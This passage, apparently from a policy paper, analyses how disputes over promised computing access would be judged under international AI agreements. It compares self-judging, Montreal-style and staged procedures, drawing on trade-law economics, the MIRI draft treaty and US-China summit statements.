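A panel may also have to decide what the frontier state promised. In *The Role of Dispute Settlement Procedures in International Trade Agreements*, Maggi and Staiger (2011) observe that most WTO disputes seem to concern vague provisions or matters the agreement does not address. Economists call such an agreement an incomplete contract because it does not settle what each side owes in every situation. A court can complete it by interpreting a vague word, filling a gap or granting an exception to a rigid rule. Their earlier paper, *On the Role and Design of Dispute Settlement Procedures* (2008), treats the wording of the contract and the powers of the court as parts of one design problem.

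A simple inequality, which is not taken from their model, shows why the two belong together. Let *m* be the share of claims that a fixed rule would misjudge and *e* the share that a panel would misjudge. If all mistakes are equally harmful and hearings cost nothing, the panel's judgement is worth having when:

*e* < *m*

The panel in the example misjudges 81 true claims and 56 false ones out of 1,100, so *e* is about 12%. Suppose the treaty instead counted any delivery below half as a failure, even one of 45% after an earthquake. If that rule misjudged 25% of claims, the panel would be more accurate. If negotiators could write a more detailed rule that misjudged only 5%, the panel should apply the rule and have little discretion.

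Two equal trading partners will each be the complainant in some cases and the defendant in others, so a court's mistakes may even out over time. But in disputes about computing access, the frontier states would always be the defendants, so a panel too willing to excuse chip shortages would hurt the restrained parties every time. If its rulings also set precedents, a possibility Maggi and Staiger examine, one mistaken ruling could reduce deliveries for years.

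Many disputes never reach a ruling. *Trade Disputes and Settlement* (Maggi and Staiger, 2018) presents a later model in which governments may settle early, carry out a ruling, or negotiate a different settlement after it. They can verify the relevant facts only imperfectly. A frontier state could settle early by buying off the strongest complainant with extra computing hours. The complainant would have its remedy, but the other 54 restrained parties would have no finding to rely on.

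### Whether states obey the result

The error rates in the example matter only if states respect the decisions. Maggi and Morelli (2003), in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2006, asked which voting rules states will obey when nobody can force them to. The members of their organisation are identical at the outset and vote on a series of joint actions, such as adopting a common standard. Each action works only if everyone takes part, but some members will find that it costs them more than it brings. An outvoted member goes along only if:

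gain from disobeying ≤ [δ / (1 − δ)] × *U*

Here *U* is the average benefit a member expects from the organisation in each period. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much a government values the next period compared with the present. Suppose *U* is 1 and an outvoted government would gain 6 by disobeying. Its future membership is worth 9 if δ is 0.9, so it obeys, but only 4 if δ is 0.8, so it disobeys.

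Governments that are patient enough can use whichever majority rule serves them best. Otherwise unanimity is the best they can do, because it never requires a government to act against its wishes. Raising the required majority from 60% to 80% does not make an outvoted government comply, since it still gains 6 by disobeying. Maggi and Morelli find that moderately patient governments do best with unanimity for high-stakes decisions and majority voting for low-stakes ones. Payments to the losing side can make majority voting easier to sustain.

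This looks like an argument for giving frontier states a veto. Maggi and Morelli suggest, as an intuition they do not prove, that the best rule among unequal members may be a veto for the powerful, who have less to lose if the organisation breaks up.

But a suspension differs from the joint actions in their model, which fail if the losing side refuses to take part. Restrained parties can lift their limits without the frontier state's help, whereas an order to hand over the missing hours would require that state to carry out a decision it opposes. The frontier state can still retaliate or leave, so the treaty must remain worth more to it than its alternatives.

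The inequality applies more directly to a restrained party whose claim fails, because it must keep to limits it wants to lift. In the numerical example, if one in five rejected claimants suspended anyway, the wrongful share would rise from 11% to about 25%. A panel therefore needs the states that lose their cases to trust it.

### When the ranking changes

The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time. Let r be the harm of a wrongful suspension relative to that of an unremedied failure. The last column gives the range of r in which the panel is the best of the three procedures. Below that range self-judgement is best, and above it the veto-prone body is best.

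| Changed assumption | Wrongful share, self-judging | Wrongful share, panel | Panel is best if r is between |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 11% | 0.16 and 6.1 |
| Real failures in 5% of years | 89% | 50% | 0.02 and 0.74 |
| Real failures in 60% of years | 23% | 3% | 0.56 and 21 |
| False claims in 5% of the other years | 11% | 2% | 1.3 and 48 |
| Panel upholds 60% of true claims and 30% of false ones | 51% | 34% | 0.55 and 1.2 |

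The results depend heavily on how often advantaged parties really fail to perform. If they fail in only 5% of years, half of the suspensions the panel approves are wrongful. The panel is as accurate as before, but it hears many more false claims than true ones. The veto-prone body is then the best choice even if the two mistakes are equally harmful.

The case for review is weaker when complainants are honest. If restrained parties suspended in only 5% of the years without a failure, about the same share of suspensions would be wrongful under self-judgement as under the panel in the original example, and fewer failures would go without a remedy. Iran's complaint about the restored American sanctions was closer to this case.

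A poor panel is useful only in a narrow range, and one that decided by tossing a coin would never be the best choice. If the veto-prone body's members were less stubborn, so that it recognised 60% of real failures instead of 20% and still approved no false claims, it would beat the original panel whenever r was above about 1.8.

On the other hand, a veto may encourage advantaged parties to fail more often, which would favour the panel. If they learned that failure usually had no consequences and failed in 50% of years instead of 30%, unremedied failures under the veto-prone body would rise from 480 to 800. A panel that reliably rejected false claims might also discourage restrained parties from making them, which would favour the panel further.

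A more serious problem is that a justified suspension can be as dangerous as a wrongful one. If a restrained party trains a dangerous model, other countries face the same risk whether or not that party really went without its computing hours. The panel approves 515 suspensions and the veto-prone body only 120. If every suspension carries the same risk, the panel remains the better choice only if the average suspension does less than about 86% as much harm as an unremedied failure. A more accurate panel could not remove the risk from justified suspensions, but negotiators could reduce it by restricting what a state may do while its limits are suspended.

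### What delay costs each side

The calculations so far assume that the panel decides at once. Suppose instead that it takes one month or six months, that states file their claims at the start of the year, and that each failure lasts all year. A justified or wrongly approved suspension runs until the end of the year, and a state whose claim fails must resume observing its limits immediately.

| Time to decide | Limits during the wait | Failure time without a remedy | Years of wrongful suspension |
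|---|---|---|---|
| None | No wait | 24% | 56 |
| One month | Stay in force | 30% | 51 |
| One month | Lapse when a state files | 22% | 98 |
| Six months | Stay in force | 62% | 28 |
| Six months | Lapse when a state files | 17% | 308 |

If the limits stay in force, each extra month adds about 38 years of unremedied failure for the restrained parties across the 2,000 checks. The frontier state could make up the missing hours later, but access to last year's chips or models is worth less. If the limits lapse when a state files a claim, each extra month adds 42 years of wrongful suspension for the other parties.

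The harm grows unevenly from month to month. A state that already has enough chips might complete a useful training run in a few weeks, but one that has to build a data centre first would need at least four more months. A one-month procedure would therefore stop some false claimants before they could train anything, while a six-month procedure would give many more time to finish.

If a decision took as long as the WTO's full timetable, about two and a half years, it would arrive long after the year in question had ended. If the limits stayed in force until then, none of the 600 failures would be remedied in time, which is worse than the result under the veto-prone body. If the limits lapsed when a claim was filed, all 560 false claims would cause a full year of wrongful suspension, the same result as if each state had judged for itself.

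## Who would decide under the AI agreements proposed so far?

Researchers have drafted AI agreements in some detail, but mainly to catch states that build more than they are allowed to, rather than states that deliver less than they promised. In the most detailed draft, the United States and China decide whether anyone has broken the agreement, and either can block a finding against itself. Work on sharing AI's benefits leaves the question of who decides to later negotiations, and official talks between the two countries have not reached that question.

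### A council of two

Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of AI, drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* in 2025. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took. The ban would also cover the United States and China, so neither would have a right to train larger models than other countries. But the two would control the agreement. A training run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either side could refuse.

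The two governments are also the only initial members of the Executive Council, which runs the agreement. Its "proactive" decisions need consensus, and each member can veto decisions by the agreement's technical body. Scher and colleagues defend this as realistic, since no agreement would work without both countries and a small council can respond quickly.

Article XI lets any party complain that another is not complying. The accused party has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the answer does not settle the matter, the complaining party can ask the Council to help adjudicate. The article sets no deadline for the Council.

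If the 60-party agreement contained this article and also promised computing access, a restrained party could complain about the missing hours, because the article covers any concern about how the agreement is working. But if the frontier state that delivered only 40% of the hours were the United States or China, it could block a finding against itself by refusing to join the consensus. A lawyer might argue that a finding of breach is not a "proactive" decision, but the draft gives the Council no way to make one except by consensus. If another frontier state had defaulted, both Council members would have to support the complaint, and they might not want to set a precedent that restrained parties could later use against them.

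Winning a complaint would not help the restrained party much either. The Council may order extra monitoring, make a party give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend stronger action. The list is not exhaustive, but these measures are meant to stop dangerous AI development or reprimand the party responsible. None of them requires a state to deliver computing hours or allows the restrained party to lift its own limits.

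The Council could also remove the promise. Under Article XIV, an amendment takes effect once the Council's members agree on it. Other parties may suggest amendments, but the Council can ignore their suggestions and pass its own amendments without their votes. If the restrained parties had negotiated a right to computing access, the United States and China could together delete it.

It would be unfair to fault the draft for not enforcing promises to deliver benefits, because it was not written to create them. Scher and colleagues want to prevent superintelligence, which they think could kill everyone, and they mention access to AI infrastructure only as one way to encourage states to join. Under Article I, the main benefit of membership is permission to own and run AI chips under supervision, a permission non-members would lack. An article on testing models adds that parties get no access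 to models they did not train unless the owner agrees. Negotiators who copied the draft's procedure into an agreement that did promise benefits would need to add a way to enforce those promises.

### Who judges a state that lifts its limits?

Under this draft, a restrained party that resumed training because a frontier state had withheld its computing hours could face attack. Article II presumes that anyone who trains a model beyond the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. The presumption would apply to this party just as it would to one that simply wanted a more powerful model. Article XII lets any party take "Protective Actions" against such a state, including cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres.

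The attacking state makes the first judgement. It needs "credible evidence" and must publish its reasons, the facilities it is targeting and the conditions for stopping. Except in emergencies, it should try measures such as sanctions first. The other parties agree not to retaliate against an action that meets these requirements. The Council then reviews whether the attack was necessary, proportionate and properly targeted, and any party can file a complaint that a state has misused the article.

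This review could restrain a middle power that attacked a rival on a pretext, if the United States and China both objected. It could not restrain the United States or China, because each could block a finding about its own attack. The draft therefore lets a strong state act first on its own view of the evidence, while a state complaining about missing benefits has to wait for the Council.

Scher and colleagues have a serious reason for the difference. They think superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, so a state that detects an attempt may not have time to wait for a vote. They also argue that states would act in self-defence whatever the treaty said, and that explicit conditions for doing so make abuse less likely. But if suspending the limits would be too dangerous even when a restrained state has a just complaint, that state needs some other remedy, such as compensation,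 and the Council has no stated power to award it.

### A council of fifteen

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an online companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has nearly the same training limits but a different decision-maker. It would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a conference of all the parties and a 15-member Executive Council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have permanent seats but no vetoes, and the conference would elect the other ten members for two-year terms.

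| | Council of two | Council of fifteen |
|---|---|---|
| Members | The United States and China at first | Five permanent members and ten elected ones |
| Usual decision | Consensus | Majority |
| Inspection of a suspected site | Consensus | Majority |
| Choice of the agency's head | Consensus | Two-thirds |
| Who pays the regular budget | The Council's members | All the parties |

The majority rule removes the veto, but the permanent seats would still protect frontier states. In the 60-party example, if the five frontier states held the permanent seats and the other 55 parties shared the elected seats in proportion to their numbers, the 15 dependent states would get about three seats and the 40 independent states about seven. The earlier genuine claim, which all 40 independent states supported and all the others opposed, would then lose by 8 votes to 7, although it would win by 40 to 20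 among all 60 parties. The results differ because the frontier states are one-twelfth of the parties but hold a third of the Council's seats.

Barring the accused state from voting would produce a 7–7 tie, still short of a majority. But the claim would then pass if a single dependent state changed its vote, whereas an accused state with a veto could block the claim however the others voted.

The frontier states could also try to stop the vote by staying away. The Council needs two-thirds of its members, or ten, to meet. If the five frontier states boycotted it, the ten elected members could still meet, but not if one dependent state joined the boycott. The conference, where each party has one vote, is a possible second route because it considers compliance matters that the Council reports to it, but the Council could not report anything if it could not meet.

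One rule in this draft protects states against delays by the agency. A party planning a training run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations must report it beforehand, and may go ahead if the agency does not respond within 30 days. This is a reversed decision rule, but a weak one, because the agency can extend the deadline as often as it likes. The party can appeal only to the agency's head or the Council. A similar rule for complaints about missing access would need a fixed limit on extensions, or the judges could postpone a decision indefinitely.

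### Leaving the agreement

A restrained party that failed to get a finding might consider withdrawal. Under Article XV of the draft by Scher and colleagues, it could leave if it "decides" that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has the same self-judging wording, but the draft's conditions for leaving are much harder. The party must give 12 months' notice and, under supervision, remove or disable every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. It must also give up equipment for making advanced chips. After it leaves, other states may still attack its facilities if they find credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence.

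A state that left because it had received too little computing power would therefore end up with even less. This makes withdrawal nearly useless as a pretext for building a dangerous model, but it also means that a state could hardly use the threat of leaving to put pressure on a frontier state that has not delivered.

Scher and colleagues admit that creating barriers to withdrawal is "challenging" in practice, and that the duty to give up chips goes beyond the precedents they readily found. They cite North Korea as a state that penalties failed to stop. In the companion draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, they describe themselves as "not well-versed in international law".

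Scher and colleagues mention one alternative that would give other countries more leverage. States could move important AI infrastructure to third countries, which could seize or destroy it if the owner withdrew. If restrained parties hosted a frontier state's chips, they could withhold them when deliveries stopped. The frontier state would presumably resist giving them that leverage, which the hosts could also abuse.

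Finke considers more generally how an agreement to limit AI should end. The paper's survey has eight entries, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris climate agreement, with notice periods of three months to two years. Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO sign an agreement limiting the computing power used for training, while some weaker states stay out.

Finke recommends that the agreement run for five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. These conditions would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. The organisation would judge whether the world was ready for more powerful AI, but Finke does not ask it to judge whether any state had received promised benefits.

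The time limit could still help a state that had not received its deliveries. On the most natural reading, the limits lapse after five years unless the parties agree to keep them. A restrained party could then refuse its consent until deliveries improved, without having to prove a breach. This leverage could take years to have an effect, since a frontier state that stopped delivering in the first year would have four years before the deadline. Frontier states could also withhold their own consent. And Finke suggests that, if unanimity proves too difficult, the consent of a chosen group of signatories could be enough. If that group consisted of the leading AI powers, restrained parties would lose their leverage.

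A party could leave earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke based that period on the fastest construction time for a frontier data centre, so that signatories could respond if an outsider started to catch up. That is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study. A restrained party with enough chips might use those four months to build its own data centre and begin training on the day its notice expired.

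Finke does not settle who decides whether the events were extraordinary enough. The paper does not cover how to handle contested withdrawals such as North Korea's. Its survey also includes Russia's contested suspension of its participation in New START, a now-expired treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons. Russia announced the suspension and accused the United States of not complying. A similar announcement under an AI agreement would directly raise the question of whether a party had breached it, and Finke's proposal does not name a body to decide.

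### Who would notice that the benefits had not arrived?

Proposals for benefit sharing focus more on missed deliveries but are less specific about procedure. Dennis and colleagues compare three things frontier states could share: the resources for developing AI, access to finished models, and money. They expect recipients to be sceptical of promises, partly because of the record on foreign aid. In 2023, only five of 31 wealthy countries exceeded the United Nations target of giving 0.7% of national income.

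Their paper includes several ways for a provider to check on recipients. A cloud company could classify its customers' work to make sure they were not training dangerous models, and a developer that offers a model over the internet can limit how people use it. With these tools, the provider can easily detect a violation and end access at once. Recipients would need equivalent tools, such as a record of deliveries that the provider could not alter, to prove that access had stopped without good reason.

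Dennis and colleagues leave it to future international talks to decide what assurances frontier states should offer. They suggest the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance as a possible forum, though they worry that UN processes are too slow for AI. But they insist that recipients help design the arrangements. That could let restrained parties demand an independent judge before they accept any limits, when they have the most bargaining power.

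The form of the benefit also affects who would discover a shortfall. Dennis and colleagues discuss, among other options, a global fund financed by frontier states and AI companies. The fund's managers could see from their own accounts who had not paid, so the parties would have less to dispute than if each frontier state counted the computing hours it provided. Accounts alone would not show whether the promised amount was adequate or whether late payment justified a suspension.

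Dennis and colleagues also cite *Chips for Peace*, a 2024 proposal by Cullen O'Keefe, as an example of making access conditional on cooperation. It is modelled on the American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s. An alliance of countries would commit to safe AI development and keep high-risk models from non-members. Conditional access gives the provider a remedy if a recipient breaks the rules. Recipients would have the same protection only if their own commitments were conditional on the provider's deliveries, and the alliance would then need someone other than the provider to count those deliveries.

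The bargain that Stafford and Trager modelled needs no judge, because the laggard resumes racing if the leader stops sharing. In the basic version, the leader shares one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so its lead stays the same. In one numerical example, each shared discovery lowers the leader's payoff by 0.45 per period, while a period of research lowers a side's payoff by 1. Both sides keep the bargain when the leader is two discoveries ahead. The laggard prefers to race if the lead is one, and the leader prefers to stop sharing if the lead is three or more.

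In this version both sides see everything that happens, but Stafford and Trager also show that such bargains can survive imperfect monitoring. They argue that a leader cannot turn a discovery into a commercial product and keep it hidden. This partly reassures a country that wants access to commercial AI, but it would not reveal a model that a frontier state kept for its armed forces. Their suggestions for wording the promise are more useful to a treaty drafter. The leader could owe all its research up to a certain date, or particular advances on a fixed schedule. Either would make a missed delivery easier to prove than a promise of "adequate" access would.

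The model is a poor guide to suspension because its punishment never ends. Once either side defects, both race until one achieves transformative AI, a breakthrough that gives its owner a lasting advantage. A treaty would need to let cooperation resume, and someone would have to confirm that the leader had started sharing again. Even if the bargain holds, the game ends when the leader makes the breakthrough, and the leader shares nothing in that period. A laggard that had held back for years would then have no threat left. Real governments would probably disagree about whether the leader had broken its promise.

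### What the United States and China have settled

The official talks have produced no method for determining breaches. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the statements each government published after the September summit in Washington. Both governments announced a communication channel for incidents and a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by the end of November. Neither statement gives anyone the power to decide whether a country has broken a commitment, and neither government promised access to technology in them.

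The two versions even use different names for the subject. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese statement still refers to an "AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents". This matters little while the two sides only exchange views. If they made binding promises, different terms in the two texts could let each government claim it had kept its word.

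The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish basic safety rules and discussed superintelligence without defining it. They also agreed that humans should stay in charge of military AI, but neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Nobody could judge compliance with this commitment until the governments specified which decisions it covered and what counted as human control.

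BigGo Finance reports that the United States reduced China's access to advanced AI chips just before the meeting by tightening export restrictions. China could not call this a breach of the September statements, because they contain no promise to supply chips.

Under a later agreement, a government could still use the incident channel to ask about a suspicious training run or a sudden loss of access before making a formal accusation. But the channel connects only two countries, so a restrained party elsewhere would have to persuade one of the leading AI powers to raise its complaint with the other, even if the complaint was about both.

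Scher and colleagues sketch a hypothetical path from talks like these to a full agreement. The second stage includes secure communication channels and shared pools of resources that would let other nations benefit from AI without building complete programmes of their own. The agreement and its complaints procedure would take effect only in the fourth stage. Countries that relied on the shared resources from the start could therefore lose them before anyone had the authority to hear their complaint.

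## Which procedure would best resist both veto and abuse in an AI agreement?

For the 60-party agreement, a staged procedure would probably be best at allowing true claims and stopping false ones. A small suspension would begin without a vote and grow only if experts confirmed the shortfall. But the procedure could not force the frontier state to meet its obligations, and the leading AI powers might refuse to sign an agreement that included it.

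### Three designs

Under the self-judging design, a restrained party may suspend its limits as soon as it "considers" that a frontier state has failed to deliver. A tribunal can later review whether the restrained party acted in good faith, as the International Court of Justice did with France.

The Montreal design copies the notice procedure in UNEP's text of Article 5, except that the restrained party declares that it has not received what it was owed, rather than that it is unable to comply. Nobody may penalise it until the next annual meeting, where its claim needs a double majority to succeed.

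The staged procedure is invented, like the 60-party agreement itself, and no existing treaty contains it. Most of its parts, however, come from rules that governments have negotiated elsewhere.

| Day | Step | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The restrained party sends a reasoned notice about a listed obligation | The Montreal Protocol's notice |
| 1–30 | The frontier state can end the matter by delivering what it owes | The 30-day wait before UN sanctions on Iran returned |
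| 31 | A small suspension begins | Interim protection under the Montreal Protocol |
| By 90 | Experts report on the shortfall | The expert group in the Trade Facilitation Agreement |
| 14 days after the report | The parties' time to overturn the finding runs out | Reversed consensus at the WTO |
| Next day | The suspension rises to its full level, if the experts upheld the claim | The WTO rule that retaliation must equal the harm |
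| On cure | The ordinary limits return | The WTO rule that retaliation ends on compliance |

The notice must concern a benefit listed in the treaty, such as a stated number of computing hours each quarter. At least 10% of the amount owed must be missing, so that a trivial shortfall does not trigger the whole procedure.

To cure the failure, the frontier state has to deliver all the missing hours, on chips at least as good as the ones it promised. A state that fails twice within a year would get no second cure period, because it could otherwise deliver a month late every quarter by curing each failure on day 29.

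The size of the suspension depends on the loss. Suppose the treaty normally limits each training run in a restrained state to 100 units of computation, and also sets a ceiling of 200 units that no suspension can lift. The temporary limit would be:

100 + (100 × the share of promised access that has not arrived)

The share covers everything the five frontier states owe the complaining party. If they promised equal amounts and one delivered 40%, the party received 88% of its total, and its limit would rise from 100 to 112. If all five delivered 40%, it would rise to 160. Until the experts report, the party gets only half of the increase it claims, and never more than 10 units. In the first case, it could train at 106 from day 31.

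The party must do the extra training in a data centre that inspectors monitor and keep the resulting model there. Once the experts certify that the frontier state has delivered everything, the limit returns to 100 and the party must switch off the larger model. The experts have ten days to certify delivery. Under the WTO's dispute rules, a panel has 90 days to decide whether a losing member has complied. The same deadline in an AI agreement would keep the suspension going for three months after the frontier state had delivered.

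A claim can fail without being dishonest, so a party is barred from filing another for two years only if the experts find that it knew its claim was false or falsified its records. Other restrained parties could still complain about the same frontier state, so the ban would not leave that state free to stop delivering to everyone.

### Wording for the notice and the default

The notice clause could read:

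> A restrained party may notify the Secretariat that an advantaged party has not delivered a benefit listed in Annex A. The notice shall name the benefit, state how much the advantaged party owed and how much the restrained party received, and include the delivery records. The Secretariat shall send the notice to all parties within 24 hours.

The clause uses "has not delivered" instead of the self-judging "considers", and it does not mention fault. A chip shortage might explain the missing hours, but the restrained party has still gone without them, and a small suspension is tolerable even if the frontier state did nothing wrong.

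The default clause decides what happens if governments cannot agree:

> The panel's finding shall take effect on the fifteenth day after publication, unless two-thirds of all parties vote before that day to overturn it. The complaining party and the accused party shall not vote or count towards the total. If the panel has not reported by day 90, the suspension shall continue at its provisional level until the panel reports.

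The closest model for this voting rule is the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996). Its 51-member Executive Council needs 30 votes to approve an inspection of a suspected test site. Once the inspectors send a progress report, the inspection continues unless a majority of all members vote within 72 hours to stop it, so a member that stays away helps it continue. The requesting and inspected states can join the discussion but cannot vote.

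In the 60-party example, 58 parties could vote, and 39 of them would have to agree to overturn a finding. Excluding every complaining party would make a finding easier to overturn when many states complain together. If all 40 independent states filed a joint claim and lost their votes, only the other four frontier states and the 15 dependents could vote, and 13 of those 19 could overturn the finding. The treaty should therefore exclude only one complaining party for each claim. The others would keep their votes, and each could rely on a successful finding to the extent of its own loss.

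A frontier state might persuade a dependent state to file first and argue the case badly. Under the WTO's dispute rules, a single panel should hear related complaints whenever feasible, and other members with a substantial interest can make their own submissions. An AI agreement could partly address the problem by adopting both rules, and could also let a second party bring the complaint again if it had new evidence.

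### Five tests

The table shows how each design would cope with five problems that have defeated or delayed other procedures.

| Problem | Self-judging design | Montreal design | Staged procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The frontier states oppose a genuine claim | The party suspends at once | Three frontier states can defeat it | A small suspension starts on day 31, and the finding probably stands |
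| A restrained party invents a claim | It may finish training before any review | It escapes penalties for up to a year | It gains at most 10 units before the finding |
| A government stalls the appointment of experts | The suspension continues without review | There are no experts to appoint | The agency draws experts by lot |
| The frontier state withholds data | The party acts on its own records | Governments vote without the figures | Unproven hours count as undelivered |
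| The losing side ignores the finding | Nothing happens automatically | Nothing happens automatically | The limits change, but deliveries may not resume |

The frontier states would find it hard to defeat a genuine claim under the staged procedure. Without the accused state, they and their dependents have 19 votes, so they would need 20 of the other 39 parties to join them to overturn the experts. The self-judging design would give the restrained party a larger suspension sooner. That would be a real advantage if the failure were as public as the American withdrawal from the Iran deal, since experts would have little to find out.

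The advantage disappears when the claim is a pretext. Suppose every frontier state has delivered in full, and a restrained party with a large data centre alleges that it received nothing. Under the self-judging design, the party could immediately train a model of any size. The Montreal design would leave the party's limits formally in force, but nobody could penalise it for ignoring them until the next meeting. Under the staged procedure, the experts could dismiss the claim during the first 30 days if the delivery records plainly contradicted it. If the records were unclear, the party could train at up to 110 units until the experts reported.

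Experts also make mistakes, and in the earlier calculation they upheld 10% of false claims. If they upheld the pretextual claim here, the 49 eligible parties that opposed it could overturn the decision with ten votes to spare. The vote gives less protection when the experts reject a genuine claim, because the claim's 39 eligible supporters are exactly enough to reverse the decision. The frontier states could keep the rejection in place by persuading one of those supporters to abstain.

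Disputes over appointments matter because the experts are the main check on both sides. The draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* requires both the inspected state and the state that requested the inspection to approve the inspectors, so either could cause delay by withholding approval. The staged procedure would instead start with a list of experts that every government accepts when it joins. The agency would draw five names by lot for each claim. It would exclude citizens of the complaining and accused states, as the WTO normally does with its panels. Experts would stay on the list until the parties replaced them, so a government could not empty it by blocking new appointments.

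Governments could still pressure the experts drawn or refuse to pay them, though advance funding would help with payment. If the experts failed to report, the suspension would stay at 106, which gives neither side everything it wants. The complaining party would have a reason to want the report because its limit could rise to 112. The frontier state would want one if it had a good defence.

A frontier state would gain less by withholding data under the staged procedure than under a vote, because the experts would count unproven hours as undelivered. Scher and colleagues' draft has a similar rule for restrained activities. If a state does not give the technical body enough access to the data behind a proposed training run, the body may refuse to permit the run. The WTO's rule is milder. Its panels have a right to seek information, but under the text a member only "should" respond promptly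 and fully.

The test-ban treaty, in the Centre for International Law's text, offers a compromise for secrets that deserve protection. A state under inspection may restrict access to protect its national security, but it must then make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it has complied, and it may not use secrecy to hide a violation. A frontier state could, for example, give the experts total chip-hours without revealing what each customer was doing. That total would not show whether the state had kept a promise to give access to its most capable models.

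Ignored findings are the hardest problem. If the experts uphold the claim and the frontier state does nothing, the restrained party can still raise its limit to 112. The frontier state cannot prevent this by refusing to cooperate, but it can keep withholding the hours and might also cut off the 40% it still provides. The treaty should treat a suspension within the cap as lawful, so that the frontier state has no excuse to retaliate. Inspectors should decide any separate complaint from the frontier state about excessive training on its own evidence. Under the WTO's dispute rules, members likewise should not link complaints and counter-complaints about distinct matters.

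A restrained party could also ignore a finding against it and keep training above 100 units. Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest a technical remedy in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025). Chips would need licences to operate, and an oversight body could revoke a violator's licences or make its chips deactivate themselves. In the staged procedure, the agency could give the extra training a licence that expires when the suspension ends.

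Control of those licences could bring the veto back. Scher and colleagues mention hardware locks that would require several parties' approval before a chip could keep running. If one of the five frontier states had to approve each licence, it could block a suspension even after losing the vote. To prevent this, the agency would have to issue the licence automatically on day 31, and no single government could be allowed to hold the key. Chip designers have not yet shown that such locks would withstand tampering by a determined state with physical access to the hardware.

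### Would the frontier states sign?

Under the staged procedure, the frontier states would give up their veto over findings about their own conduct. In return they would get a limit on every suspension, a chance to cure any breach, and protection against invented claims. They might prefer this to a treaty under which the few restrained parties with large data centres could judge for themselves whether a frontier state had failed to perform.

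They might also prefer to buy off those few parties and offer the others nothing. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist, even though it would give the United States and China control of the council. The test-ban treaty is another warning. Its negotiators agreed that an accused state should not vote on an inspection, but the treaty has never entered into force, and neither the United States nor China has ratified it.

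If governments cannot switch off one another's chips, Finke expects reputation to be the main thing that keeps great powers in compliance. An official finding against a frontier state that had signed would then damage its reputation, even if the suspension that followed was small. But the risk of that damage also gives a great power a reason to refuse a procedure it cannot control.

As a concession, negotiators could let a simple majority of the 58 eligible parties overturn a finding. The table shows how many governments would have to change sides to produce the wrong result.

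| Votes needed to overturn | To overturn a correct finding for a genuine claim | To save a wrong finding for a false claim | To preserve a wrong rejection of a genuine claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 (two-thirds) | 20 | 11 | 1 |
| 30 (simple majority) | 11 | 20 | 10 |

A simple majority would make it easier for frontier states to defeat a correct finding, but also easier to correct the experts' mistakes. Negotiators should choose a two-thirds rule if they trust the experts, though a simple majority might suit both groups if they expect frequent mistakes. Neither rule gives the frontier states a veto, so the strongest objection to the whole procedure is still that those states might refuse to sign.

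### Is a 12% larger training run worth having?

A restrained party could reasonably complain that the suspension is too weak. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year as methods improve. At that rate, a party that stayed at 100 units could match today's 112-unit model after about 38 days if it had the better methods. The extra 12 units are worth even less if progress is now faster, and they are worth nothing to a country without a data centre.

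The suspension would matter more if several frontier states failed. With no access, the limit would double, which equals about seven and a half months of progress at the same rate. Negotiators could also base the increase on the accused state's own shortfall. The limit in the example would then rise to 160 instead of 112, an advantage of about five months. But the four frontier states that had delivered in full would face a much larger training run because of one state's failure.

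Compensation would be a better remedy for most of the 55 restrained parties. Each frontier state could pay the price of three months' access into a fund before the agreement took effect. If the experts upheld a claim, the fund would automatically buy the missing hours from another supplier. Under the WTO's rules compensation is voluntary, so the losing government can refuse to offer it. A fund would avoid that problem until the money ran out. It would help little in a general chip shortage or if the other frontier states refused to sell.

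The objection is still partly right. A fund would help countries that want computing access, and a finding of non-performance would help those that want to put political pressure on the frontier state. But neither would persuade a frontier state to comply if it valued the computing hours it withheld more than its deposit and reputation. A restrained party would have to decide before joining whether it could accept that risk.

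### Are the deadlines too slow?

The full suspension could take 105 days to begin. Finke puts the United States about seven months ahead of China in AI models, so the procedure would take about half that lead. The procedure would be much faster than a WTO case but slow for a company waiting for access to a new model.

Other drafters have chosen much shorter deadlines. The test-ban treaty requires a state to explain a suspicious event within 72 hours, and the treaty's Council must rule on an inspection request within 96 hours. Scher and colleagues hope that their deadlines, also measured in hours and days, will persuade states to wait for a ruling before they act alone.

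Experts who had recorded deliveries throughout the year might report by day 45, and the 90-day limit would apply only when one side disputed the records. The 30 days for a cure would be harder to shorten, because a frontier state with a genuine equipment failure needs time to repair or replace its chips. Negotiators can still largely meet this objection for computing hours, but it is stronger for access to models, because a party that receives a model three months late may have missed most of the model's useful life.

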